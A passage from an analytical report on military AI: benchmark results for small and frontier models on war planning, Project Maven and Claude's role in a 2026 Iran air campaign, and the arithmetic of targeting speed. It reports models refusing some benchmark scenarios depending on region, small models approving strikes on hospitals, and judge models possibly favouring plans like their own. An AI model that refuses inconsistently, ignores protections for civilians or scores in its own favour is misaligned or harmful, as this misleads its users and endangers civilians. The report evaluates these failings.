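| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cloud | 85–92% | 83–90% | 8–18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick (large open-weight) | Cloud | 76–82% | 70–78% | 3–5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B (small open-weight) | Laptop | 31–38.5% | 25–30% | 1–2% |
| The same small models at 4 bits | Laptop | 7.5–14.5% | not given | not given |

Frontier and small models also made different kinds of mistakes. Frontier models tended to misjudge proportionality, the balance between military advantage and harm to civilians, when several aims competed. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Models that noticed the legal problem usually followed the law, so most violations came from failing to notice it. Letting models reason first raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, and raised it from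 38.5 to 42.4 per cent in the one small model that could do so.

Small models also did badly at tactics, averaging 0.17 to 0.22 at full precision against 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.6. Poor information hurt every model. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the intelligence with contradictory reports, Claude's score dropped to 0.48, still more than double the small models' scores with perfect information.

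WARBENCH's speed results are weaker evidence about small models. The researchers set a limit of five seconds per decision, and the small models took 17 to 31 seconds on a laptop with an RTX 4090 graphics chip. Even when quantised to 4 bits, they met the limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. Five seconds may suit a crew shooting at an incoming missile, but a commander needs longer just to read a plan. The paper gives no times for the frontier models, so the test doesn't show that they would have done better.

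The software probably slowed the laptop as well. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the data the chip must read for each token to about a quarter, but it cut the decision time by only 35 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that some compressed formats take a long time to unpack.

The marking has a conflict of interest because the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also being tested. Among both the frontier models and the large open-weight ones, the judges scored higher on compliance than the other models. They may be better at the task, or they may give higher marks to plans that resemble their own. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 scenarios and found that the three agreed with the experts in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. Bias could therefore change the order of the cloud models, which are only a few points apart, but it is very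 unlikely to explain the gap of more than 35 points between them and the small models.

The choice of small models is a more serious weakness. The test included no models between 4 billion and roughly 400 billion parameters, although the laptop's graphics chip had 16 GB of memory, enough for a 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. OpenAI had released a model of that size, gpt-oss-20b, five months before the tests began. Two of the three small models dated from 2024, which is old for this field. A buyer in 2026 would be unlikely to choose any of the three for planning, so the results describe the low end of small models better than they describe what a laptop can do.

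### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in four ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with the whole disagreement.

Whether a small model can replace a frontier model probably depends most on the task. The answer to a question about a field manual is already written down, and fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat it. FitzGerald and colleagues describe their aim as "knowledge injection, rather than reasoning improvements". When they added examples of step-by-step reasoning to the training data, results got worse. A plan for defending a city has no reference answer to memorise, and the commander has to weigh the enemy, the ground, the civilians and the law together.

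A model's size and age also matter a great deal. On a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as tabulated by Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b scored 49 in 2025 and GPT-5 scored 69. Phi-3 Medium, a larger relative of one of the models in WARBENCH, scored 13. EdgeRunner's starting model, gpt-oss-20b, was therefore much closer to the frontier than any model WARBENCH ran on its laptop.

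The effect of tuning is unknown. WARBENCH tested only stock models, and EdgeRunner didn't compare its tuned model with the stock version on military questions. Tuning might help a model follow the law of war, since most violations came from not recognising a protected site, which is partly a matter of knowledge. But EdgeRunner's questions don't show whether its model would apply a rule during a battle without being asked about it.

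Storing weights in 4 bits cannot explain the disagreement by itself, because EdgeRunner's results also come from a 4-bit model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format, whereas Li and colleagues compressed 16-bit models themselves. In the tests described earlier, 4-bit storage made an 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse at predicting text and a 24-billion-parameter model hardly worse. Phi-3 Mini's compliance in WARBENCH fell from 35 to 12 per cent, far more than those tests would suggest. Slight degradation may leave a model unable to do a task it could barely do before, so a planner should test the compressed version on the task itself and not rely on general scores.

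A fairly cheap experiment could separate these causes by running the stock gpt-oss-20b, EdgeRunner's version and a newer model of about 30 billion parameters through the 136 scenarios, and asking GPT-5 the doctrine questions with the manuals attached. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports using small models to look up doctrine, with a human reader who can check the manual, but not letting a 4-billion-parameter model propose strikes.

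### How far local models trail the frontier

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US force that refuses to use Chinese models therefore waits about three months longer for the same performance.

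Open-weight models lag further behind frontier models in some military skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months in May 2026, but at six to seven months for cyber operations in October. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of spatial reasoning in which models judge photographs of furniture assembly.

Open models also lag further behind on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them 8 to 10 months behind on these tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards questions they have seen. EdgeRunner's questions are secret from outsiders, but the company that trained the model knows them, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent this.

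Most of the leading open-weight models are far too big for a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (问舟 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Holding the weights alone would take 18 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips. A force could run such a model in a headquarters or perhaps in a portable data centre on a large ship, and no outside company could switch it off. WARBENCH suggests that it would perform worse than a frontier model, since the large open-weight models it tested complied with the law of war 3 to 16 points less often than the frontier models.

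Laptop-sized models are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about the same in February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months before. Because the score is uncertain, the lag could be anywhere from about 3 months to more than a year. The best model available that month, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. That 12-point gap is one and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

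Even the 8 GB module has gained from this progress. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 19 for Llama 3.1 8B from the year before, and nearly matched o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024. But it reaches that score by reasoning at length, and at the 19 tokens a second that NVIDIA measured on the module, a 2,625-token answer would take over two minutes. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

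People who use these models for programming report something similar, though from personal impressions rather than measurements. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, runs Google's Gemma 4 26B on a 2022 Apple computer with 64 GB of memory and estimates that it reaches about 75 per cent of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, calls Qwen the first local model that makes sense as a general intelligence, but found that the laptop became uncomfortably hot.

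Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, is more cautious after using local models in a small software business. The graphics card paid for itself in two or three months, but Ellis still doesn't trust the models without supervision. They sometimes repeat themselves endlessly or make things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. This complicates EdgeRunner's cost argument, because round-the-clock monitoring saves the most money but also has the least supervision.

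If models that run on a laptop stay 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, they should match the general ability of the frontier models in WARBENCH by about February 2027. For a task with a fixed standard, such as finding the right paragraph in a manual, a force only has to wait until laptop models reach that standard. In cyber defence the standard rises whenever the attackers get a better model, so a defender who relies on a laptop model would stay behind.

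### What makers of military models say troops need

Several start-ups argue that general ability is the wrong measure. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (March 2026) interviews their founders and investors, who say that troops need models with military knowledge that work without the cloud and indicate when their answers are uncertain. All of them have a commercial interest, but they also talk to military customers, and some of their claims can be checked against the two studies.

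Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator who co-founded Smack Technologies, argues that models need the knowledge of experienced people, which "doesn't exist in doctrinal manuals". If he is right, EdgeRunner's method of training on military documents covers only the easier part of what a model needs to learn. Markoff also says that models like Claude cannot work out where each munition must be, to the second, in a large strike. WARBENCH doesn't test timing that fine, but general-purpose models with no special military training wrote far better plans on it than small models did. Military expertise may improve a model, but there is no sign yet that it makes up for a large difference in general ability.

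Jason Rathje, who runs the public-sector business of the start-up webAI, says defence organisations want "control over the model, the data, and the infrastructure it runs on". An open-weight model of any size provides that when it runs on a government server. Pete Walker of the defence firm IntelliGenesis criticises big models for telling users what they want to hear, and wants software that challenges their assumptions. Neither study shows that small or military models are better at this.

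Refusals are a more concrete complaint. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the WARBENCH scenarios. All three frontier models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused those set in the former Soviet Union. A commander can't rely on a tool that refuses to answer depending on the region. The small models almost never refused, but they approved strikes on hospitals, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model is good. EdgeRunner says it is preparing tests of refusals.

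Sherman Williams, whose firm AIN Ventures invests in defence start-ups, argues that a model that is "85% as capable" but runs on a poor network at the front is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that troops can't reach. Taken literally, the figure means that a unit that can have only one of the two should choose the local model when its connection works less than 85 per cent of the time. But a unit can have both. If the connection works 90 per cent of the time, a unit that uses the frontier model when it can and the local one when it can't gets 98.5 per cent of the full benefit, compared with 90 per cent from the frontier model alone and 85 per cent from the local model alone. On these figures, the local model is a good backup but a poor replacement, except for units that are mostly cut off.

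The rule also gives a wrong answer a value of zero, although a wrong answer can do harm. A unit that loses its link and gets no plan relies on its officers, but a plan that targets a hospital may leave it worse off than no plan. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time is useful for looking up a maintenance procedure, because the mechanic will soon notice a mistake. A model with the same accuracy could be too dangerous for choosing targets unless a person checks every answer, and that person may not have the time.

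Contract terms, as well as hardware limits, keep frontier models off frontline devices. OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks allows only cloud access. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, presented this as a safeguard because autonomous weapons need to run models on board. Putting a faster chip on a drone would not remove this restriction. But the restriction does not apply to downloaded copies of gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had already published and which EdgeRunner now adapts for soldiers' laptops.

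## What drove US use of AI in the Iran war?

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and stopped at a ceasefire 38 days later, provides the strongest case for model ability as the driver of military AI. US forces planned strikes with the help of Anthropic's frontier model Claude. Its users had working connections to data centres, so they did not have to fit the model onto a 25-watt module or wait for a better chip in the field. If a large improvement in model ability raises military use by itself, it should have done so here.

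### How Maven works

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search the drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it at first but left after its employees protested. The data company Palantir became the main partner and built the Maven Smart System, a shared on-screen map that combines feeds from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024.

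Vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in a satellite image or drone video. The user selects a target, and the software compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft and weapons that could attack it. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

Language models let users question documents and detections in plain English, build assistants for routine tasks, and search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote the book *Project Maven*, said in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that these models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets.

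Maven depends on cloud data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft are among its suppliers. It runs on classified networks, where few commercial models are available. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on those networks, through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. When the war began, Claude supplied Maven's language functions.

### When the models were not good enough

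Maven's early history fits the ability explanation well. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, the project first sent its vision software to Somalia, where special operators found it useless and disconnected it. The software judged each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It was later useful at times, and once spotted a person in the bushes whom every human analyst had missed, but more than half its detections were still wrong.

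Accuracy fell sharply again whenever the terrain changed. Manson told The Wire China that models trained on desert footage were 30 per cent accurate or less in the Philippines, and that in Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Contractors retrained them on new satellite images of Russian tanks, and accuracy recovered. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then used Maven to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

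Troops rejected Maven while it was usually wrong and adopted it once it improved. The improvement came from fresh, well-labelled pictures of the right terrain, which an army can collect without access to a frontier model. Any claim about Claude's contribution needs separate evidence.

### Where the figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from

That evidence is mostly one set of numbers. Steckler writes that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000 after being added to Maven and streamlining users' work. Manson got the numbers from a single unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery.

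Manson's own wording is different. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from the book, the official describes the US going from "being able to hit under a hundred targets a day" to a thousand, and then to five thousand with language models. The official was describing capacity, not counting targets processed or struck. The excerpt doesn't name Claude, but Steckler's attribution is reasonable, since CSIS reports that Anthropic's models had supplied Maven's language functions until then. The figure also predates the Iran war, and is given without a test, staff size or error rate.

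Even the baseline is unclear. It probably means how many targets staff could find, check and match with a weapon in a day, which is how Steckler reads it. It can hardly mean how many the air force could physically bomb, because US aircraft attacked far more than 100 targets a day over Iraq in 2003.

### What limited the strikes

The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. About 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, which appear when aircraft are already in the air. The table compares the official's estimates with counts of targets that people passed on or struck. The figures for the first day and the later pace come from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

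| What the number counts | Targets | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Daily capacity before Maven's vision models | under 100 | NGA official, in Manson |
| Daily capacity with vision models | 1,000 | NGA official, in Manson |
| Daily capacity with language models as well | 5,000 | NGA official, in Manson |
| Locations passed to Ukraine on the busiest day | 267 | Kraus |
| Struck in Iran in the first 24 hours | over 1,000 | CSIS |
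| Struck in Iran per day after day 10 | 300–500 | CSIS |
| Struck in Iran per day, average of 38 days | about 340 | Department of War |

At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have handled every target of the campaign in under three days. At 1,000 a day, the capacity the official credited to vision models alone, it would have needed 13 days. Strikes reached 1,000 a day only on the first day, when US forces were working through a list that Central Command had built up over years. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said the thousand strikes that day did not "have to be because of AI".

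Comparing the number of strikes with targeting capacity doesn't prove that Claude's extra capacity went unused, because analysts may process many candidates for each one they approve. At 340 strikes a day, the 1,000 candidates a day that vision models allowed would cover about three per strike, and the 5,000 possible with Claude would cover about 15. If analysts processed ten per strike, the language model was necessary. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published the actual ratio of candidates to strikes.

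CSIS attributes the slower pace after the first day mainly to weapons, aircraft and crews. Tomahawk and other long-range missiles cost about $3.5 million each and were scarce. Once Iran's air defences were weak, aircraft could fly close enough to drop guided bombs that cost under $100,000 each, and strikes picked up between days 7 and 10. Then the pace settled because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 combat flights and more than 11,000 targets by 28 March. At one flight per target, striking 5,000 targets a day would have taken about 13 times as many flights a day as the US flew.

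Munitions counts also support this. A tally by the Payne Institute, published by the think tank FPRI (2026), put coalition use at 5,197 munitions in the first 96 hours. It found that the coalition was running out of high-end systems for long-range strikes and regional defence, but not of bombs. By day 16 the total was 11,294, according to RUSI, so average daily use had fallen from about 1,300 to about 500. The US Navy fired more than 850 Tomahawks in the first month, a rate that worried some in the Pentagon, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), citing the Washington Post.

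One of CSIS's explanations does concern processing. As the original target list ran out, staff needed time to identify new targets, validate them and prepare each attack. Maven is meant to shorten this work, so a better model could have raised the pace somewhat in the later weeks, when the easy targets had gone. CSIS presents this processing time only as a likely cause and does not estimate how much it mattered.

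### Ability, speed or a simpler workflow?

If language models did raise capacity fivefold, the gain could have come from their ability, from how fast they produce text, or from a simpler way of working that a less capable model would also have allowed.

Inference speed is the least likely driver. If Claude had written 2,000 tokens about each of 5,000 targets in one day, it would have produced 10 million tokens, an average of 116 a second. That is less than the 155 tokens a second that EdgeRunner's researchers got from GPT-5 as a single user. Reading the intelligence would have added to the load, but the total would still have been small for a data centre. A faster chip would have saved an analyst a few seconds on tasks that Central Command told Manson used to take hours or days.

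Much of the gain probably came from bringing the data together. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Maven, said that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Halving collection time would leave about 17 times as much time for analysis, even without AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. He later said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

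Timing supports this reading. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024, so most or all of that reduction in staff came before Claude arrived. The number of Maven users also grew steadily, without a jump when Claude was added. Palantir says it doubled every six months for more than two years, starting well before the partnership. Palantir sells the system, and counts every six months could hide a small jump, but if a new model had driven uptake by itself, the increase should have been clearer.

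The language models' ability still matters for some tasks. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and suggest what an enemy intends. A simple search tool cannot do that. But no published measurement separates the benefit of this work from the time saved by having everything on one screen.

### Transport planning

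US Transportation Command, which moves American troops, cargo and wounded personnel around the world, used Maven during the war for work other than targeting. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), the command's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, said that specialists built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. One searched diplomatic cables for news that could affect bases or overflight rights. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander a morning summary of the past 24 hours, including which movements had run late, which used to take four or five people hours.

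Samuelson credited two changes. The command moved its data scientists from another building onto the operations floor, where staff brought them problems and expected a first version within 24 hours. Palantir's software also already linked the data on aircraft and cargo, so each new application could use it immediately. Neither change was a new model. A language model presumably wrote the summaries, but without those links even an able model would have had no current data to summarise. The evidence is one official's account, with no figures on errors or on how many of the 33 tools people kept using, though Samuelson said some remain in service.

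### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over contract terms just as the war began, which created a rough test of how much the choice of model mattered. Anthropic allowed military use of Claude but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the first strikes, that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and that on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

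Claude nevertheless kept running on classified networks and supporting operations in Iran after the declaration, Manson told The Wire China. Supporters of the ability explanation can read this as a sign of how much the military valued the model. But Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Claude stayed in use because the Pentagon was "single-threaded on one vendor" and connecting another model to classified systems takes much more work than switching one on in a public cloud.

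The 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven's share had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The rest was due to follow by the end of the month. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had agreed to supply models for classified networks, and Michael's remarks indicate that Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Even with a direct order, the Pentagon needed months to replace one model, although Palantir describes its software as able to work with any model.

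Michael said that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". That is the only public comparison, and it comes from an official who was defending the decision. The intense bombing had probably ended before most of the switch, so nobody could compare the models under the same pressure. The Pentagon has released no before-and-after figures for targets handled or mistakes made.

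Use of Maven kept growing, from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven from 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). If Claude's particular strengths had driven uptake, its removal should have slowed this growth, but there is no sign that it did.

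The result is weaker evidence about model ability in general, because the Pentagon replaced one frontier model with others of similar quality. A proper test would give some of Maven's users a much weaker model, such as one small enough to run on a laptop, and count the targets they handled and the errors they made.

Access terms had a clearer effect, because the military lost its main language model over them without any change in the model's ability, price or hardware. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Bot Mutiny reported. The loss was limited because rival developers accepted the Pentagon's terms. If there had been only one frontier developer, the same dispute could have left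 Maven with no frontier model.

### GenAI.mil

Most military staff encounter language models on GenAI.mil rather than in Maven. The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT arrived about eight weeks after the early July date OpenAI had expected (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*).

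About three million military and civilian personnel can use the site, the number in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. That number does not measure how many of them use it or how often.

One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieves as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil also offers frontier models, so model ability cannot explain much of the gap. The official blamed missing connections, because the site had no interface for other software, could not read the official's email and did not let the official build agents. Other users may have fewer limits, since a GenAI.mil team was teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents in July. Another official has refused to look at any staff product that has not gone through AI at least once, which raises usage regardless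 of what the model can do.

### Faster targeting and the outcome of the war

Hegseth said on the day after the ceasefire that the US had achieved "every single objective", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said about 80 per cent of Iran's air defences had been destroyed. Critics answer that the number of targets is weak evidence of success. Steckler compares the campaign with Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of attack sorties proved a poor measure of progress. Manson, talking to Hendrix, quoted the former defense secretary Jim Mattis's remark that targetry is no substitute for strategy. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* noted that, while the bombing continued, Iran was still retaliating and the Strait of Hormuz was closed. In late November the Kurdish outlet Rudaw was still reporting mined tankers in the strait and a deadly Iranian drone strike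 in Kuwait.

There is also no good evidence that AI made the strikes more accurate. Shabibi's investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), found no evidence to support advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. A rise in deaths does not by itself show that the software chose targets badly, because more strikes can kill more civilians even if each is as careful as before. A more useful measure would be civilian deaths per strike against similar targets.

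The Pentagon committed to Maven without waiting to learn whether these criticisms of AI's usefulness were right. On 9 March, the tenth day of the war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating fires.

### Links that a stronger enemy would cut

Iran could do little to disrupt Maven's connections, because US aircraft controlled the sky over much of the country and the data centres were out of reach. China could attack satellites, relay aircraft and the bases where the data arrives. Manson said in the Carnegie podcast that American dependence on satellites becomes very dangerous if an enemy attacks them. Large constellations such as Starlink partly address this, since the network can keep working after losing some satellites. Kraus notes that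 satellites are also harder to jam or shoot down than drones, which helps protect Maven's supply of pictures.

If the links failed, headquarters staff could lose access to Claude's successors and the live map at the same time, and forward units would have only what their own computers could run. The US has tried to prepare for this by putting Maven's vision models on drones and uncrewed boats meant to defend Taiwan. Manson reports that this has gone poorly. Spray on a boat's single camera made the software lose track of ships, the algorithms arrived late, and drone makers preferred to use their own. Better chips would not fix these problems, but each boat would still need enough onboard computing to run a working model.

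## How much time does faster AI save between detection and strike?

During the Iran war, faster text generation would have saved Maven's users only seconds on tasks that had once taken hours. American and Chinese military writers still expect AI to win battles by letting one side decide before the other can. Whether a faster model could do that depends on how much of the time between detection and strike is spent waiting for the model.

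### The side that decides faster

The belief goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the OODA loop. In a dogfight, a pilot who completes the cycle sooner acts on current information while the opponent is still reacting to old information. After a few rounds, the slower pilot's moves no longer fit the situation. Boyd later applied the idea to whole armies. He considered orienting, or making sense of what one sees, the most important step, so a side that misreads the situation gains nothing from acting quickly.

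Joint all-domain command and control is the Pentagon's plan to apply this to an entire force. It aims to link the sensors and weapons of all the services, so that an army radar can pass a target straight to a ship or an aircraft. Ruzic notes that the plan assumes "decision superiority", the ability to make better decisions sooner than the enemy. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy had the same aim, according to *DOD releases AI adoption strategy* (Clark, 2023).

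PLA Daily (2021), the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, reports that the time from detection to strike fell from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. It also reports that in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike a target made the two steps almost simultaneous. These figures probably describe the quickest strikes of each war, not typical ones.

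Even so, the figures give little support for crediting AI. The loop became about 430 times shorter between 1991 and 2003, before armed forces had useful vision or language models. Better data links, guided weapons and aircraft waiting overhead are more likely causes. The drones of 2020 saved time mainly by carrying the camera and the weapon on one aircraft, so nobody had to pass the target to another unit and wait for its missile to arrive.

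### The January 2026 strategy

The bluntest official statement of this belief is in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on 9 January. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells senior officials to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of "AI deployment velocity".

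The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

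The best-known order requires the AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. If a vendor releases a model every three months, a force that takes 30 days to install each one uses the previous version a third of the time, while a force that takes six months is always two versions behind.

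Nearly all of this concerns how fast the Pentagon adopts AI. Hegseth asks for measures of "operational cycle-time" in the pace-setting projects, but the strategy sets no target for the time between detection and strike or for model latency. Newer models aren't necessarily faster, since many recent ones reason at length before they answer. The 30-day target would therefore give troops more capable models, but might not shorten the time from detection to strike.

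In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Dotterrer defends the target by arguing that a capability spreads to adversaries during every week of testing. The argument is strong for a tool that drafts staff papers, where a user can spot and correct a bad answer, but weaker for software that proposes targets, because testing may reveal that the new version mistakes buses for missile launchers.

### Dissipative warfare

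China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), long studied American and NATO command methods to catch up. Kania (2025) finds that the PLA now sees AI in command decisions as a chance to challenge Western military dominance. According to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 analysis by the American research centre CNA, Chinese writers expect AI to speed up the whole OODA loop, and some expect it to favour the side that moves first. The 2021 newspaper article calls decisions that rest only on a commander's experience dull and slow.

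An earlier PLA Daily article (February 2020) says that past wars had a "human in the loop" and future ones will have "data in the loop". The passage is about reconnaissance, where software would clean data and search for patterns while people assist, so it doesn't imply that the PLA would let software order a strike.

Dissipative warfare is a more ambitious theory, which Wang Ronghui, a former teacher at the PLA's armoured forces academy, set out in two PLA Daily articles in May 2023 and September 2025. K. Tristan Tang summarises both in the Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare*. Wang borrows the idea of entropy, or disorder, from physics. Whereas the side with more people, minerals and factories wins a war of attrition, the side that wins in dissipative warfare keeps its own system in order while spreading disorder through the enemy's, until the enemy can no longer function as a whole.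 This requires a fast closed loop of sensing, decision-making, action and evaluation. Wang's methods include economic blockade and diplomatic isolation as well as force, and a state can use them in peacetime.

Tang expects the PLA to adopt the concept to some degree, because its newspaper published both articles and the theory fits the official textbook on strategy. But the articles are weak evidence of what the PLA will do. One writer wrote both, the same forum has printed about 130 articles on AI since 2023, and Tang found no further public discussion of the concept.

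Ruzic goes further, concluding that Wang's theory treats Western "decision latency", the time that human review, certification and audits take, as the opening to attack. This link is Ruzic's interpretation. Tang's article, which Ruzic cites for it, describes the fast loop and the disorder it should cause but does not mention human review.

Ruzic's term also covers delays of very different lengths. Reviewing one strike takes minutes, while Ruzic puts Western weapons programmes at five to ten years and adversaries' adaptation cycles at six to eighteen months. An enemy who can redesign a jammer in weeks benefits far more from slow weapons programmes than from the time spent reviewing a strike. Ruzic proposes to shorten the long delays by having ethics boards for battlefield tests decide in 72 hours instead of six months, while people would still oversee the systems.

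China's command system could cancel some of the speed China hopes to gain from AI. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that the Communist Party filters intelligence for political reasons, so military AI may be trained on censored reports, and that top-down command leaves officers little room to adapt. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists political risk, bias, unreliable software and a shortage of trustworthy data among the obstacles to AI in command. It also suggests that, apart from any gain in speed, leaders who worry about corrupt generals might want such systems as protection against disloyalty.

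### A 20-minute example

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher and a distant battery fires a missile at it. The times here are assumptions for illustration. A model takes half a minute to find the launcher in the footage. Transmission between the drone, the headquarters and the battery takes 2 minutes. A person reviews the target for 5 minutes, and staff take 5 more to assign a weapon. The missile then flies for 7.5 minutes, long enough to cover about 110 km at 250 metres a second. The whole chain takes 20 minutes.

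A model ten times as fast would finish in 3 seconds and save 27 seconds, about 2 per cent of the total. Even an instant answer would save only 30 seconds, because speeding up a step cannot save more time than that step took. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The table compares other changes to the same chain.

| Change | Time saved | Share of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs ten times as fast | 27 s | 2% |
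| Model runs on the drone, which cuts transmission to 10 seconds | 1 min 50 s | 9% |
| Battery stands half as far away | 3 min 45 s | 19% |
| Staff assign the weapon during the review | 5 min | 25% |
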